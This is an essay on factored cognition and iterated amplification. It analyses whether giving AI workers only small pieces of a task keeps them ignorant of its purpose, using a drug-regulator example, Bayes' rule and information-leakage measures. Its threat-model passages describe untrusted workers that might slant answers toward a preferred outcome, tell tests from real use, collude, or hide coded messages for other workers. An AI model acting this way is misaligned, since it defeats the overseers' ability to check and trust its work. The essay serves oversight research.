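# How much a worker can infer about a whole task from one small piece of it

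## Dividing a task among workers who each see one piece

Factored cognition is a way of solving a large problem by splitting the reasoning into many small, mostly independent subtasks and giving each to a separate worker, which may be a person or a machine-learning model. Each worker sees what it needs for its subtask and passes on its answer. AI safety researchers became interested in the method during the 2010s because some questions people want to ask an AI system are too large for any one person to answer or even check, but a person may be able to handle small pieces of them.

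OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses the example of defending a computer network. No one can manage every detail of a large network's security, but a person can split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Each part can be split again, until the task is small enough for a person to do, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

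*Factored Cognition*, a project page by Ought, a non-profit that studied the method, starts with a thought experiment. A person with a computer can answer a certain set of questions in 15 minutes. That person could answer more by handing up to 100 tasks to equally able assistants, who also get 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers come back immediately. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, the second level has 10,000 workers and the third has a million. Ought wanted to know which problems such an arrangement could and could not solve, given that no worker knows the whole problem.

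### How the tree of workers arises

Ought built software for running such arrangements with human workers, and Andreas Stuhlmüller's talk *Factored Cognition* (2018) explains how it works. Each question opens a workspace for one person, who can reply, write notes on a scratchpad, or ask sub-questions. Each sub-question opens a new workspace for a different person, who can ask sub-questions too. This creates a tree, with the original question at the root and the smallest subtasks at the leaves. A worker's parent question is the one a level up, which the worker's subtask helps to answer. Each workspace also has a budget that its user divides among the sub-questions, which keeps the tree from growing without end.

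A workspace receives nothing from other workspaces except its question and the answers to its sub-questions. If each person gets only 15 minutes and one workspace, nobody can build up an understanding of the problem that isn't in the written record.

Many questions are about something far too long to include in the question itself. Stuhlmüller gives the example of asking why the protagonist of a certain book crashed the car. Ought addressed this with pointers, which are references to a text or list that a worker can pass along without opening. A worker can apply an instruction to every item on a list without knowing the content of the instruction or the list. The tree as a whole can therefore handle a lot of material even though each subtask input (everything the worker sees for its subtask, including wording, names and format) stays very short.

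### Iterated amplification

A tree of people is slow, and its size grows exponentially with the number of levels. Stuhlmüller points out that automating 90% of the work would not be enough, since a tenth of an enormous tree is still enormous. Whole branches have to be removed, and iterated amplification does this by training a model to give the answers that a branch would have given.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the procedure. A human expert, H, receives a question Q. H thinks of a useful subquestion, and a copy of the model X answers it. After a fixed number of subquestions, H writes an answer A to Q. H and the copies of X together form the "amplified" system. X then trains on the pairs of Q and A, so that it learns to give directly the answers that the amplified system reached in several steps. The improved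 X replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats.

At first X answers at random, so it doesn't help H. H can still answer a few easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. With X's help on easy questions, H can answer slightly harder ones, and X learns those answers too. If all goes well, X ends up approximating what an exponentially large team of copies of H would say. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and it produces most of the training data.

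Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* illustrates the same scheme with a personal assistant. A human trains a first model to do an assistant's job about as well as the human would. The human then has one copy find a time for the client's team meetings, another choose lunch and another balance the budget, and combines the results. This team makes better decisions than a single copy but takes much more time and money to run. The next model therefore learns to reproduce the team's decisions quickly, and copies of that model make up the next team.

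Christiano and his co-authors tested the procedure only on toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-written program stood in for the human. X, the model being trained, learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained directly on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of worked decompositions, while direct training needed tens of millions of examples. They say these experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

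The experiments are also a poor guide to what a worker knows. H never saw the whole of the material, but X took in the entire network or table of facts before answering its subquestion. X had no other knowledge, since it started from random behaviour and its whole language had between 10 and 30 symbols, so the experiments cannot show what a worker might guess about the outside world. After training, the tree is no longer used. The finished model answers the large question itself, and may well do so by looking at the whole problem. A narrow view is therefore a property of the tree and of any system that keeps using one, and does not carry over to the model that the tree produces.

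Later work used pretrained language models as the workers, meaning models that had already learned from a very large body of text before being given a task. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), for instance, had language models break questions into subquestions and answer those separately. Such a worker can apply a good deal of knowledge about hospitals, courts, companies and AI laboratories to a one-line subtask, besides anything it may learn by training on subtasks.

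### Why keep each worker's view small

There are three separate reasons, and people do not always keep them apart.

One reason to show each worker only a small piece is to reduce the effort each decision takes. A person can't study a hundred-page design document for every question about it, so H can work through it only if each decision needs a small part. Small views also make the work easier to automate. Many subtasks recur in identical form, and Stuhlmüller notes that a system can then reuse the earlier answer. Ought was interested in small views because recording people as they took explicit steps in narrow contexts was the only concrete way it knew to get training data on how people think. Small views make each piece easy enough to record, copy or hand to a model, though the whole tree of subtasks can still take a lot of work.

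Another reason to divide a task is to protect workers from misleading inputs. Some text will make a given worker fail badly: a persuasive but false argument, a threat, an odd string that trips a model. The less a worker reads, the fewer such texts can reach it. If the number of possible inputs is small enough, somebody could in principle check the worker on all of them, which is why Christiano has suggested numerical limits. Stuhlmüller says that short questions and answers reduce "a particular class of potential security vulnerabilities". The 2023 experiments with language models offer modest support. When the researchers gave the models a biased context, accuracy fell by 3.6 points if the models answered subquestions in isolation, compared with 10.5 to 34.1 points for the four other methods. However, ordinary step-by-step reasoning in a single context gave the most accurate answers overall.

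The remaining reason for dividing a task is that it keeps workers ignorant of the whole. A worker cannot slant its answer toward an outcome it prefers if it cannot tell what the answer is for, or save its good behaviour for the checks if it cannot tell who is checking. This is attractive when the workers are not fully trusted, but the founding texts support this reason least. Ought includes workers' lack of the big picture in its definition of factored cognition but does not claim it as a safeguard. Stuhlmüller's talk lists only easier automation and better security as advantages of a small view.

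The discussion below concerns workers' ignorance of the whole task. Limiting what each worker sees can also make it cheaper to run and harder to trick, and those benefits can remain even if the worker knows exactly which decision it is serving. But if workers can infer the purpose from their one piece, nobody should count their ignorance as a safety measure.

### What a worker might work out

Christiano and colleagues sketch a tree of subtasks for a realistic task, choosing between two designs for a public transit system. The leaves of the tree differ considerably in how much they reveal. One is to evaluate current transit usage, which identifies the field. Another is about interest rates on debt and whether borrowing for the project is feasible, which could be part of almost any large construction scheme. Neither leaf shows that the overall task is to compare two designs.

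An invented example will serve from here on. A drug regulator has to decide whether a medicine already on sale should be withdrawn, and it uses a tree of workers to help. Part of the tree looks like this:

- Should the drug be withdrawn?
  - How much good does it do the patients who take it?
  - What would those patients take instead?
  - Does it cause serious harm?
    - Do reports from doctors show an unusual pattern?
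    - In the main trial, did patients on the drug have more heart attacks than patients on a placebo?

To answer the last of these, a worker higher up counts the heart attacks in each group and writes a subtask for somebody else. That somebody receives the following and nothing more:

> 14 events among 3,200 patients in group A, 6 among 3,150 in group B: is the difference larger than chance would explain?

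The worker can do this job without further help, because the calculation doesn't depend on heart attacks, the drug or the regulator. The rates are about 4.4 and 1.9 per thousand. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives a probability of roughly 8% that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, which is above the 5% threshold that many researchers use for statistical significance.

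Situational knowledge is what a worker knows or can infer about the circumstances of its subtask. It has five parts here, which are best treated separately because a worker may have one and lack another.

The parent question is the easiest to infer because it is only one step above the worker's piece. Somebody has two groups of patients and wants to know whether they differ. To infer the question exactly, the worker would have to know that the events are heart attacks and that group A took the drug. It would need to know much less to infer that somebody is comparing a treatment with something else.

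The purpose is the decision or product that the whole task serves, in this case a ruling on withdrawal. It lies three levels above the worker. The same comparison of two groups might also serve the manufacturer, a journal's referee or a doctor writing guidelines, so a worker that correctly identifies the parent question can still be wrong about the purpose.

Stakes are the consequences of a wrong answer. Even if the worker guesses that a regulator is considering withdrawing the drug, it doesn't know whether two thousand or twenty million people take the drug, or whether they have an alternative. It also can't tell how much the decision depends on its answer, because the regulator may have five other trials that all point the same way.

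The overseers are the people or systems that set the task, check the answers or train the worker on them. In the example, they might be the regulator's statisticians, or a program that gives the same subtask to three workers and compares their answers. The most important thing to know about overseers is whether they are running a test. The regulator's staff might include figures from an old case, where they already know the right answer, to see how the workers do. They could use the same sentence in the test as in the real task, so a worker trying to tell the two apart would have to look for evidence beyond the wording or rely on its estimate of how often people test workers with such questions.

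Finally, the worker can't tell from the sentence about groups A and B where it sits in the tree: how far down it is, how many others are working beside it, whether any of them has the same question, or who will combine the answers. The sentence doesn't even show that there is a tree, since a student with a homework problem could have typed it.

A person picked at random might see only an arithmetic problem about patients. A statistician who has spent years on drug trials would notice that the groups are almost equal in size, that the events are rare, and that whoever wrote the question said "events" and "group A" where most people would have named the illness and the treatment. We can't tell from the question alone how much of the regulator's situation the statistician could reconstruct, or whether a language model that has read thousands of trial reports could do better.

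## The argument that a narrow view keeps a worker ignorant

Anyone who counts a worker's ignorance as a safeguard relies on three premises:

1. Each worker sees only a small piece of the task.
2. A small piece reveals little about the whole.
3. A worker that does not know the purpose or the stakes cannot fit its answer to a harmful plan for the whole.

If all three premises hold, the drug regulator could use workers it doesn't trust. Their answers might still be wrong, but no worker would have slanted its answer to keep the drug on the market or to get it banned. The weakest premise is that a small piece reveals little, because how much it reveals depends on what the worker already knows, and the regulator has little control over that.

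### Keeping the view small

A cap on length does not make a view narrow. The worker who compares groups A and B receives 22 words, while the worker at the top of the regulator's tree receives only five, "Should the drug be withdrawn?", which state the purpose of the whole task. Workers near the top also combine everyone else's answers, so those with the most influence on the result know the most about it. The argument can therefore apply only to the lower part of the tree, unless the system hides the top question from any single worker, as a method called meta-execution tries to do.

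A worker's view also has to stay small over time. A worker that remembers a thousand subtasks from the same case can put them together, so each subtask needs a fresh copy of the worker with no memory of the other subtasks. A worker's view includes the answers to its own sub-questions and any messages that other workers hide in their answers for it to find.

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed a stricter version of the same idea. MDL stands for minimum description length, the size of the most compact specification of a system. A powerful AI system would rewrite a learning system to be as compact as possible while still passing tests of its ability to learn. Facts about the world would mostly drop out, because they take up a lot of space and can be taught again later. The developers would then teach the compact learner one specialty, tracking how much information it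 received. After each task they could restart it from a saved copy, so that nothing it learned in one task would carry over to the next.

This proposal limits both what a worker reads with its task and what it knew beforehand. In Drexler's example, a system that has never seen any language can't guess a dictionary, because it can't tell whether the words should be Chinese, English or Klingon. A tree of pretrained language models limits only what each worker reads, because the workers have already learned vocabulary in pretraining.

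### How little a piece has to reveal

A small piece reveals little only if many different tasks could have produced it and the worker can't tell which of them are likely. This is easiest to arrange in formal subjects. A theorem prover that receives one lemma may be unable to infer whether the lemma will help to design a bridge or a cipher. Drexler thought the limits on what a system could infer would sometimes be clear, but that they "may be extraordinarily hard to judge" when the system receives samples of informal knowledge about the world. He also accepted that in some fields the tasks themselves would carry information about seemingly unrelated parts of the outside world.

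The regulator's subtasks are of the informal kind, and a subtask that doesn't reveal the case to one worker may reveal it to that worker's better-informed successor.

A worker also does not need to be sure how its answer will be used. Suppose it wants the drug to stay on sale and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its answer will reach a regulator. If it loses nothing by slanting the answer when that guess is wrong, it has reason to slant it, just as it would if it were certain. Ignorance deters such a worker only if its chance of guessing right is very low or if somebody is likely to catch and penalise wrong answers.

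A worker that wants to protect the drug, and has guessed what its answer is for, may still not know which verdict would help the drug, because the question about groups A and B does not show which group took it. A verdict of "larger than chance" counts against the drug if group A took it, and in the drug's favour if group A took the placebo. The neutral labels help to hide this, although a worker may well suspect that people who ask about an excess of "events" usually put the treated patients first.

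### Harm that needs no knowledge of the purpose

Workers find it harder to carry out a shared plan when they know little about one another's situation. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, also by Drexler, argues that successful collusion tends to get harder as the participants differ more in their knowledge, capabilities, situations and roles, and as those roles become more adversarial (auditors and competitors, for example). This supports the premise about harmful plans, though less strongly when the tree's workers are all copies of one model. Those copies see different subtasks but share the same knowledge and leanings, so two of them may choose the same slant without communicating.

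The premise also covers only harm tailored to a particular case. A worker could do damage just by following a general rule, such as "whenever a question compares harm in two groups, put the difference down to chance". The worker would only need to recognise this kind of comparison to apply the rule, which would favour dangerous drugs in every review that used the worker. Faulty training could produce such a rule without any intention to protect drug makers.

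An answer can also do harm by persuading whoever reads it. A worker far down the tree might ignore its subtask and instead make a stirring argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. It can do this without knowing who that person is or what they asked. The workers above pass on whatever persuades them, and in a very large tree many such messages may compete. The most persuasive will get furthest up the tree, and they may not be true, even if every worker means well.

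Steps that look harmless separately can also combine into something unwanted. Paul Christiano, who helped to devise iterated amplification, gives the example of a system that asks one worker "What does the user want?" and another what behaviour would be best according to those values. Each question is reasonable, but together they make the system pursue its own estimate of the user's values, which may be mistaken, when the user wanted a helper that takes correction. A narrow view makes this harder to notice because neither worker sees both steps.

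*Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a reply to Christiano, raises a related doubt. Christiano's approach depends on human workers having some notion of corrigibility, which roughly means being helpful to users and keeping them in control, and on that notion surviving when the work is split up. A person who would object to a harmful project may see nothing to object to in a one-line calculation. Hiding a task's purpose to prevent sabotage therefore also hides it from workers that might raise the alarm.

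### Christiano's argument about misleading inputs

Christiano has a separate argument for small inputs, which is easy to confuse with the argument from ignorance. He assumes that workers nearly always make an honest effort to help. Some of their failures are random, such as an irresistible urge to do harm that a worker might have one day in a million. A large group can cope with that, because two members are very unlikely to fail at once. But if a clever argument persuades a worker to sabotage the group, showing it to ten copies of that worker produces ten saboteurs. Christiano uses "attack" to mean a sequence of messages like this, which makes a worker stop cooperating.

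One of his examples is a worker that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". If the system gives each word to a different worker, no worker sees the whole phrase. This protection doesn't depend on keeping workers ignorant of the task's purpose. Each worker could know which document its word came from, who wrote it and why, and would still avoid the failure as long as it didn't see the phrase.

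Most attacks will not split up so neatly, so Christiano wanted a general measure of how complex a question is. He imagines asking a well-meaning person to pick a question at random. The person might type random letters, think of something from their own life, or toss coins to work down through a hierarchy of topics. Half of the time, however, the person picks a question at random, imagines answering it, and takes one of the subquestions that arise. Let µ(Q) be the probability that this whole process produces the question Q. The complexity of Q is then

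k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, complexity is measured in bits. A question with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being drawn has a complexity of 10 bits, and each additional bit halves that chance.

Christiano's hope depends on two levels of complexity: kᴬ, the complexity of the simplest attack that works on a single worker, and k⁰, the complexity of questions too simple to split further. If k⁰ is lower than kᴬ, the group can break every dangerous question into pieces too simple to contain an attack, so an attack on the group must be more complex than an attack on one worker. Repeatedly building groups out of such groups raises the required complexity until no attacker could find an attack that works.

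All this depends on subquestions being simpler than the questions they come from. Suppose that each question has N subquestions, and that Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that have Q′ among theirs. To arrive at Q′ through Q₁, the random picker must decide to take a subquestion (probability ½), pick Q₁ (probability µ(Q₁)) and then choose Q′ out of N (probability 1/N). Multiplying these gives µ(Q₁)/2N. Adding up the same product for every possible parent gives

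µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

The left side is larger because the picker might also hit on Q′ in some other way.

Now take one of those parents, Q. The subquestion Q′ is simpler than Q if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q), and the inequality guarantees this whenever µ(Q) is at most 1/2N of the total Σµ(Qᵢ). Q's share of this total is also the probability that a reader would assign to Q being the parent, if they had seen Q′ and knew how often the picker picks each possible parent. So if such a reader cannot guess the parent with a probability above 1/2N, Q′ must be simpler than all of its parents.

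In Christiano's example, N = 16, so each parent may have at most 1/32 of the total, as when 32 equally likely questions all lead to the same subquestion. Since 32 is 2⁵, the subquestion must lack about 5 bits of information about which parent it came from. With only four equally likely parents, the inequality would allow µ(Q′) to be as low as about one eighth of µ(Q), so the subquestion could be up to 3 bits more complex than its parent.

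His example of a good subquestion is "when did [a] happen?", where [a] stands for some event. The answer might help settle whether the event caused the Great Depression, or, for a different parent question, whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. An attacker who carefully constructs one parent question has little influence over a subquestion that so many others also produce. If the subquestion reveals which question it came from, the attacker may keep most of that influence.

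### Why the condition does not establish ignorance

Christiano's argument and the argument from ignorance are both reasons to prefer subtasks that many different questions could have produced, which helps to explain why people confuse them. But his condition concerns the parent question, one level up, and the purpose of the whole task may lie several levels higher. A regulator might ask for the same test on figures for heart attacks, strokes, liver failure and dozens of other conditions. A worker could find 32 parent questions equally likely and still be certain that all of them belong to a review of one drug.

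Conversely, if a worker can guess the parent question but not who the answer is for, the subtask fails Christiano's condition even though its purpose stays hidden.

His condition also measures guessing against µ, which is the wrong standard for this purpose. µ describes which questions a well-meaning person would think up, but a real worker may know much more about which questions people are asking. For example, the worker may know which drugs are under review this year or how a particular agency words its requests. That worker may therefore consider some parents much more likely than others, even when all thirty-two are equally likely under µ.

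Even for protection against attacks, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A very simple subquestion can have a high µ because people often think of it directly, whether or not anyone can guess its parent. Christiano adds that real questions come from a spread of possibilities, which in effect increases the number of parents. He also says his definition of complexity can't be the right one and expects a better one to replace it. He suspects a better analysis would need heavily overlapping subquestions, so that any small set of them could have come from a much larger set of questions.

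### How small an input would have to be

Christiano roughly estimated a safe limit from how many questions people could test. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 in a year, and ten people produce two million. He suspected that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. A year's work by ten people would then equal 20 million to 2 billion random questions, so testing the equivalent of 100 million (10⁸) seemed easy to him.

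He feels fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ questions contains no attack, feels quite unsafe assuming this for numbers like 10³⁰, and is unsure where in between the attacks would begin. These are guesses rather than measurements, and they concern a thoughtful human expert who has been warned what to look for, not language models. They also have no bearing on how much a worker might infer from a question that contains no attack.

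William Saunders, who wrote an account of Christiano's approach, treats the two figures as sizes for the set of all inputs a worker might receive, and translates them into familiar units. The last column of the table gives the bits per unit that his figures imply.

| What the worker sees | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs | Bits per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 | 4 |
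| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 | about 2.6 |
| Words in any order from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 | about 13.3 |
| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 | 20 | about 4.7 |

The range of 10 to 38 words for typical English looks too high. Distinguishing 10⁸ possibilities takes 26.6 bits and distinguishing 10³⁰ takes 99.7, so both ends of the range work out at about 2.6 bits per word, equivalent to only six equally likely candidates for each next word. Words may be that predictable in the middle of a long text, but a ten-word question offers little context to predict from. At 6 bits per word, the range would be about 4 to 17 words.

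The question about groups A and B is 22 words long, so it is either within Saunders's range or already beyond it. Keeping the wording constant would not bring it down to the safe end of that range, because the four numbers alone allow 10¹² different inputs if each count of events can take 100 values and each group size can take 10,000.

Inputs that language model developers would call short have far more possibilities still. These models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible inputs of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but 100 tokens make roughly 75 English words, and even at Saunders's 2.6 bits per word there are about 10⁵⁹ plausible texts of that length, far above the number that worried Christiano.

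Saunders distinguishes high-bandwidth from low-bandwidth oversight, which people had been discussing as if they were the same. (His "overseer" is a human worker who answers questions inside the tree, not someone who checks the workers.) In high-bandwidth oversight, a person has between 15 minutes and a day and may read as much as they can in that time, including requests in ordinary language. In low-bandwidth oversight, everything the person reads, including the original question and the answers to sub-questions, must come from a limited set of inputs. The person can pass along other material but cannot read it.

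The 15-minute workers that Ought imagined are high-bandwidth, as is a language model with a 100-token subtask. Saunders warned against judging one arrangement by the merits of the other. High-bandwidth oversight is easy to picture and could start soon, but he understood Christiano's optimism to be mainly about the low-bandwidth kind. The same warning applies to claims about workers' ignorance, because a safety case for workers who see six pixels doesn't cover workers who each see a paragraph.

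### Replacing the worker with a table

If the input limit is so small that the worker can only ever receive, say, 10⁸ different inputs, somebody can collect its answer to each one in advance, check the answers and store them in a table. The tree then uses the table instead of the worker. This is a good reply to every worry about what the worker might infer, because a table can't act on a guess about regulators and drugs, and it gives the same answer in a test as in real use.

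Checking 10⁸ answers at 30 seconds each would be a large but possible job, taking a little over 400 people a year of full-time work. With 10³⁰ inputs, a machine that checked a billion answers a second would need about 30 trillion years.

An untrustworthy worker could still slant the table's entries as it fills them in. The checkers would have to notice, which is straightforward for a calculation but much harder for a matter of judgement. Correct entries can also combine badly, as in Christiano's example of the user's values. A human worker also has some advantages over a table, such as recognising a question despite a typing error and answering it properly.

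The more serious doubt is whether such a table could do the job at all. Christiano describes the worker it replaces as impoverished, able to respond only to the billion most common questions, and he accepts that the system would lose some abilities, such as translating a sentence as well as someone who can read all of it. He doesn't know whether enough of these workers together could still solve arbitrarily hard problems. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a tree of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could do it. People would have to work out in advance how to reason in tiny explicit steps, even about philosophical questions that nobody yet knows how to settle. Saunders said this made him more nervous about the whole approach.

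The table makes the worker's ignorance unnecessary only when the input is small enough for someone to check every case. Most of the work people want done involves larger inputs, such as a paragraph of ordinary English, so what the worker can infer still matters.

### Limits on time

Factored cognition usually limits how long a worker has as well as how much it reads. In a 2019 forum discussion, someone asked whether the time limit makes the system safer. They imagined a model that could give the answer an average person would reach after thinking for any chosen length of time, and asked whether one run of 1,000 days would be more dangerous than many runs of ten minutes.

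One reply was that the time limit normally saves money. If training needs a billion examples, it is far easier to collect them from people thinking for ten minutes than from people thinking for 1,000 days. On this view, the safety comes from training the model only to answer the question posed, and not, for example, to slip coded messages into its answers. This training would matter more than the time limit, because workers that could exchange coded messages could continue a train of thought from one ten-minute run to the next.

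That reply relies on the worker's honesty, which the argument from ignorance was meant to make unnecessary. If the training succeeds, it matters much less whether the worker can guess the purpose. If it only partly succeeds, ignorance might still be a second safeguard, but a time limit would do little to provide it, because a worker can recognise a drug trial in less than ten minutes. The person who asked the question expected the ten-minute examples to be at most a tiny fraction of what such a model learned from. Most of its training would consist of tasks such as predicting text that people had already written, some of it after thinking about a problem for a year.

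## How much a small input can reveal

The premise that a small piece reveals little about the whole is a claim about probability, so we can calculate when it holds. A worker's conclusion from its subtask input should depend on what it believed beforehand and on how much more likely such an input is under one purpose than another.

### Updating a guess

Bayes' rule combines these two quantities. In terms of odds, it is

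odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this input if the guess is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the guess is wrong.

Suppose that one in every 51 questions like the one about groups A and B serves a decision about drug safety, and the other 50 concern crop yields, factory defects, school results and so on. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Before the worker reads the input, it then gives a drug-safety decision odds of 1 to 50, or a probability of about 2%. The probabilities it gives to the possible purposes at this stage are its prior.

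The question mentions "patients". If 40% of drug-safety questions contain that word and only 1% of the others do, the likelihood ratio is 40. The word then raises the odds that this is a drug-safety question from 1:50 to 40:50, which is an increase in probability from about 2% to 44%.

Suppose instead that the regulator removes the medical vocabulary. A few clues remain, such as two large groups of almost equal size, but these might be only 1.5 times as common in drug-safety questions as in others. The odds are then 1.5 to 50, a probability of about 3%, so the worker has learned almost nothing.

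The inference also depends on the worker's prior. If another worker knows that half the comparisons it receives come from drug regulators, it starts with odds of 1 to 1, and the neutral wording raises them to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. That makes it surer of the purpose than the less informed worker was after reading "patients".

A second clue can raise the odds further. Suppose "events" is three times as common in drug-safety questions as in the others. If the two words occur independently within each kind of question, seeing "events" as well as "patients" raises the odds of a drug-safety question from 40:50 to 120:50, a probability of 71%. But people who write "patients" are probably more likely to write "events" too, whatever their purpose, so the second word should raise the odds by less than that.

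### Measuring leakage

Bayes' rule deals with one input and one guess. Somebody designing a tree of workers needs a figure that covers all the inputs a worker might receive. Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, provides one. It studies programs that take in a secret and produce output an observer can see. Here the secret is the purpose of the task, the observer is the worker, and the visible output is the subtask input.

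Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), starts from an observer who gets a single guess. The vulnerability of a secret, V, is the probability of its most likely value, which is also the observer's chance of guessing right. Seeing the program's output may change the best guess. Smith therefore works out the chance of a correct guess after each possible output and averages these chances, giving more weight to outputs that occur more often. Leakage compares the vulnerability before and after:

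leakage = log₂ (V after ÷ V before).

For example, if a task has eight equally likely purposes, the worker's chance of guessing the right one, V, is 1/8 before it reads anything. If reading its input raises V to 1/2, a fourfold increase, the leakage is 2 bits.

Most earlier work measured leaks with Shannon entropy, a measure of average uncertainty. Smith uses two small programs to show how badly this can mislead. In the 16-bit case, each program takes a secret number between 0 and 65,535. The first prints the whole number if it is a multiple of 8 and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last three of the number's 16 binary digits. By Shannon's measure, the first leaks less, about 2.2 bits against 3. Yet an observer of the first program can guess the secret at least one time in eight, compared with one time in 8,192 for the second.

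A tree of workers could have the same flaw. If one subtask in eight names the drug and the rest reveal nothing, the average uncertainty about the purpose stays high, but an eighth of the workers know what they are working on. Smith adds that such an observer can tell whether it has learned the secret, so if a wrong guess would raise an alarm, it can wait to guess until it is certain. Likewise, a worker that wanted to keep a drug on sale could answer honestly until it received a subtask that named the drug.

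### A ceiling on leakage

An input limit stated as a number of possible inputs does put a ceiling on leakage. Suppose a worker can receive any one of n inputs. Take one of them, i, and let h be the worker's best guess at the purpose after reading it. The probability that the worker receives i and also guesses right is

P(i | h) × P(h).

P(i | h) cannot be more than 1, and P(h) cannot be more than V before, which is the probability of the most likely purpose. Each input therefore adds at most V before to the worker's overall chance of being right, and there are n inputs, so

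V after ≤ n × V before.

Seeing an input that is one of n possibilities can multiply a worker's chance of guessing the task's purpose in one try by at most n, so the input leaks at most log₂ n bits. Smith proves that the leakage is exactly log₂ n bits if all purposes are equally likely, the purpose determines the input, and all n inputs can occur.

A worker may not need to name the exact purpose. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) extends the measure to observers who benefit from a partly right or nearly right guess, or who have several tries, by giving each guess a score called its gain. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) gives a general form of the ceiling that holds for every prior and every way of scoring guesses, as long as no guess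 scores below zero. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) shows that the ceiling also covers hidden facts the system's designer never thought of, and that it still holds if the observer decides what to guess only after seeing the output.

Outside knowledge can make a harmless-looking input revealing. In an example that Alvim and colleagues repeat from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, someone who knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman can learn his height from a statistic about Lithuanian women, even though the statistic doesn't mention him. But Alvim and colleagues prove that the leakage stays within a limit set by the program alone, however many such connections an observer knows about.

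These guarantees hold, but for inputs of any useful size the ceiling is far too high to keep a worker from learning about the task. Christiano's figure of 10⁸ possible inputs amounts to 26.6 bits. Picking one purpose out of a million takes only about 20 bits, and determining whether a task is a test takes one. The table applies the ceiling to a few hidden facts, assuming all possible answers are equally likely beforehand.

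| What the worker tries to guess | Bits needed | Highest possible chance with 10⁸ inputs | Most inputs that guarantee a chance of 10% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 8 billion people the task concerns | about 33 | 1 in 80 | 800 million |
| Which of a million purposes it serves | about 20 | certainty | 100,000 |
| Which of a thousand purposes it serves | about 10 | certainty | 100 |
| Whether it is a test | 1 | certainty | none, since the chance starts at 50% |

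The ceiling is the most a worker could learn, and a real worker will probably learn less. To identify one purpose in a million from 10⁸ possible inputs, the worker would need each purpose to have its own distinct inputs, and it would need to know which inputs belong to which purpose. Nobody writes subtasks that way. Much of the possible variation in the question about groups A and B, for example, comes from its four numbers, which would vary similarly for many purposes. Smith's measure also assumes an observer with unlimited computing time, so a real worker may miss what that observer would find.

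However, a very small input can reveal whether a task is a test. If the regulator's staff always rounded the figures in test questions and never did so in real ones, a worker that had noticed this could tell whether a question was a test from the rounding alone.

The limit on what a worker can learn rises quickly if the worker sees several subtasks, because two inputs with n possibilities each make n² combinations. How much the worker actually learns depends on how the subtasks are related. Smith compares two kinds of yes-or-no test for finding a secret, each of which leaks one bit when used once. With 20 tests of the form "is it exactly this one?", an observer can sort a million possibilities into only 21 groups, but with 20 of the form "is it higher than this one?", the observer can find any one of the million. A low limit for each subtask therefore gives little protection if workers remember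 earlier subtasks or pool what they have seen.

### What an average conceals

Smith's leakage and the ceiling are both averages over all the inputs. Suppose there are a million equally likely purposes and only two possible inputs, and the system sends one of those inputs only when a regulator is deciding whether to withdraw a drug. The worker's average chance of naming the purpose can rise from one in a million to at most two in a million, but a worker that receives the rare input is certain of the purpose.

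*Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) gives a less extreme example, with three equally likely secrets and two ways of producing an output from the secret. In the first, an observer's best guess is right 67% of the time whichever output it sees. In the second, the best guess is right 67% of the time after the most common output, 50% after the next, and 100% after the rarest, which occurs one time in six. Both average 67%, double the chance of guessing correctly without seeing an output, so by Smith's measure both leak one bit.

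The paper proposes measuring each output separately, using the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any possible secret. For the rarest output in the example, that factor is 3. A designer can then limit this factor for every output, or for all but a small fraction of cases. Even a small fraction may be too many in a large tree. With a million subtasks, an exception for one in 10,000 allows 100 workers to learn any amount.

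Counting correct guesses can also make leakage look smaller than it is. Alvim and colleagues consider a test that detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm in 7% of healthy people, used in a population where one person in 125 has cancer. A positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8% to about 9.4%. The best guess is still "no cancer", so the leakage measured by a single guess is zero.

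In the drug example, neither wording raises the probability of a drug-safety decision above 50%, so the best guess remains "something else" and the leakage is again zero, even though "patients" raises the probability from 2% to 44%. A worker that loses nothing by slanting its answer would do so even when the probability is below 50%. A better measure for this situation gives a correct guess a higher score when the case is rare. With scores that exactly offset the rarity of cancer, the cancer test multiplies the observer's expected gain by 1.83.

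### When an input reveals nothing

If an input is equally likely under every purpose, every likelihood ratio is 1, so reading it leaves the odds unchanged. Computer scientists call this noninterference. The measure that Issa and colleagues use is zero in this case and no other. Thinking longer doesn't help the worker, because nothing in the input favours one purpose over another. Christiano's condition on guessing the parent question is a weaker requirement of the same kind.

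An input can be useful even if it is independent of the purpose. The question about groups A and B would be independent of the purpose if everyone who needed such comparisons sent the same ones equally often and in the same words.

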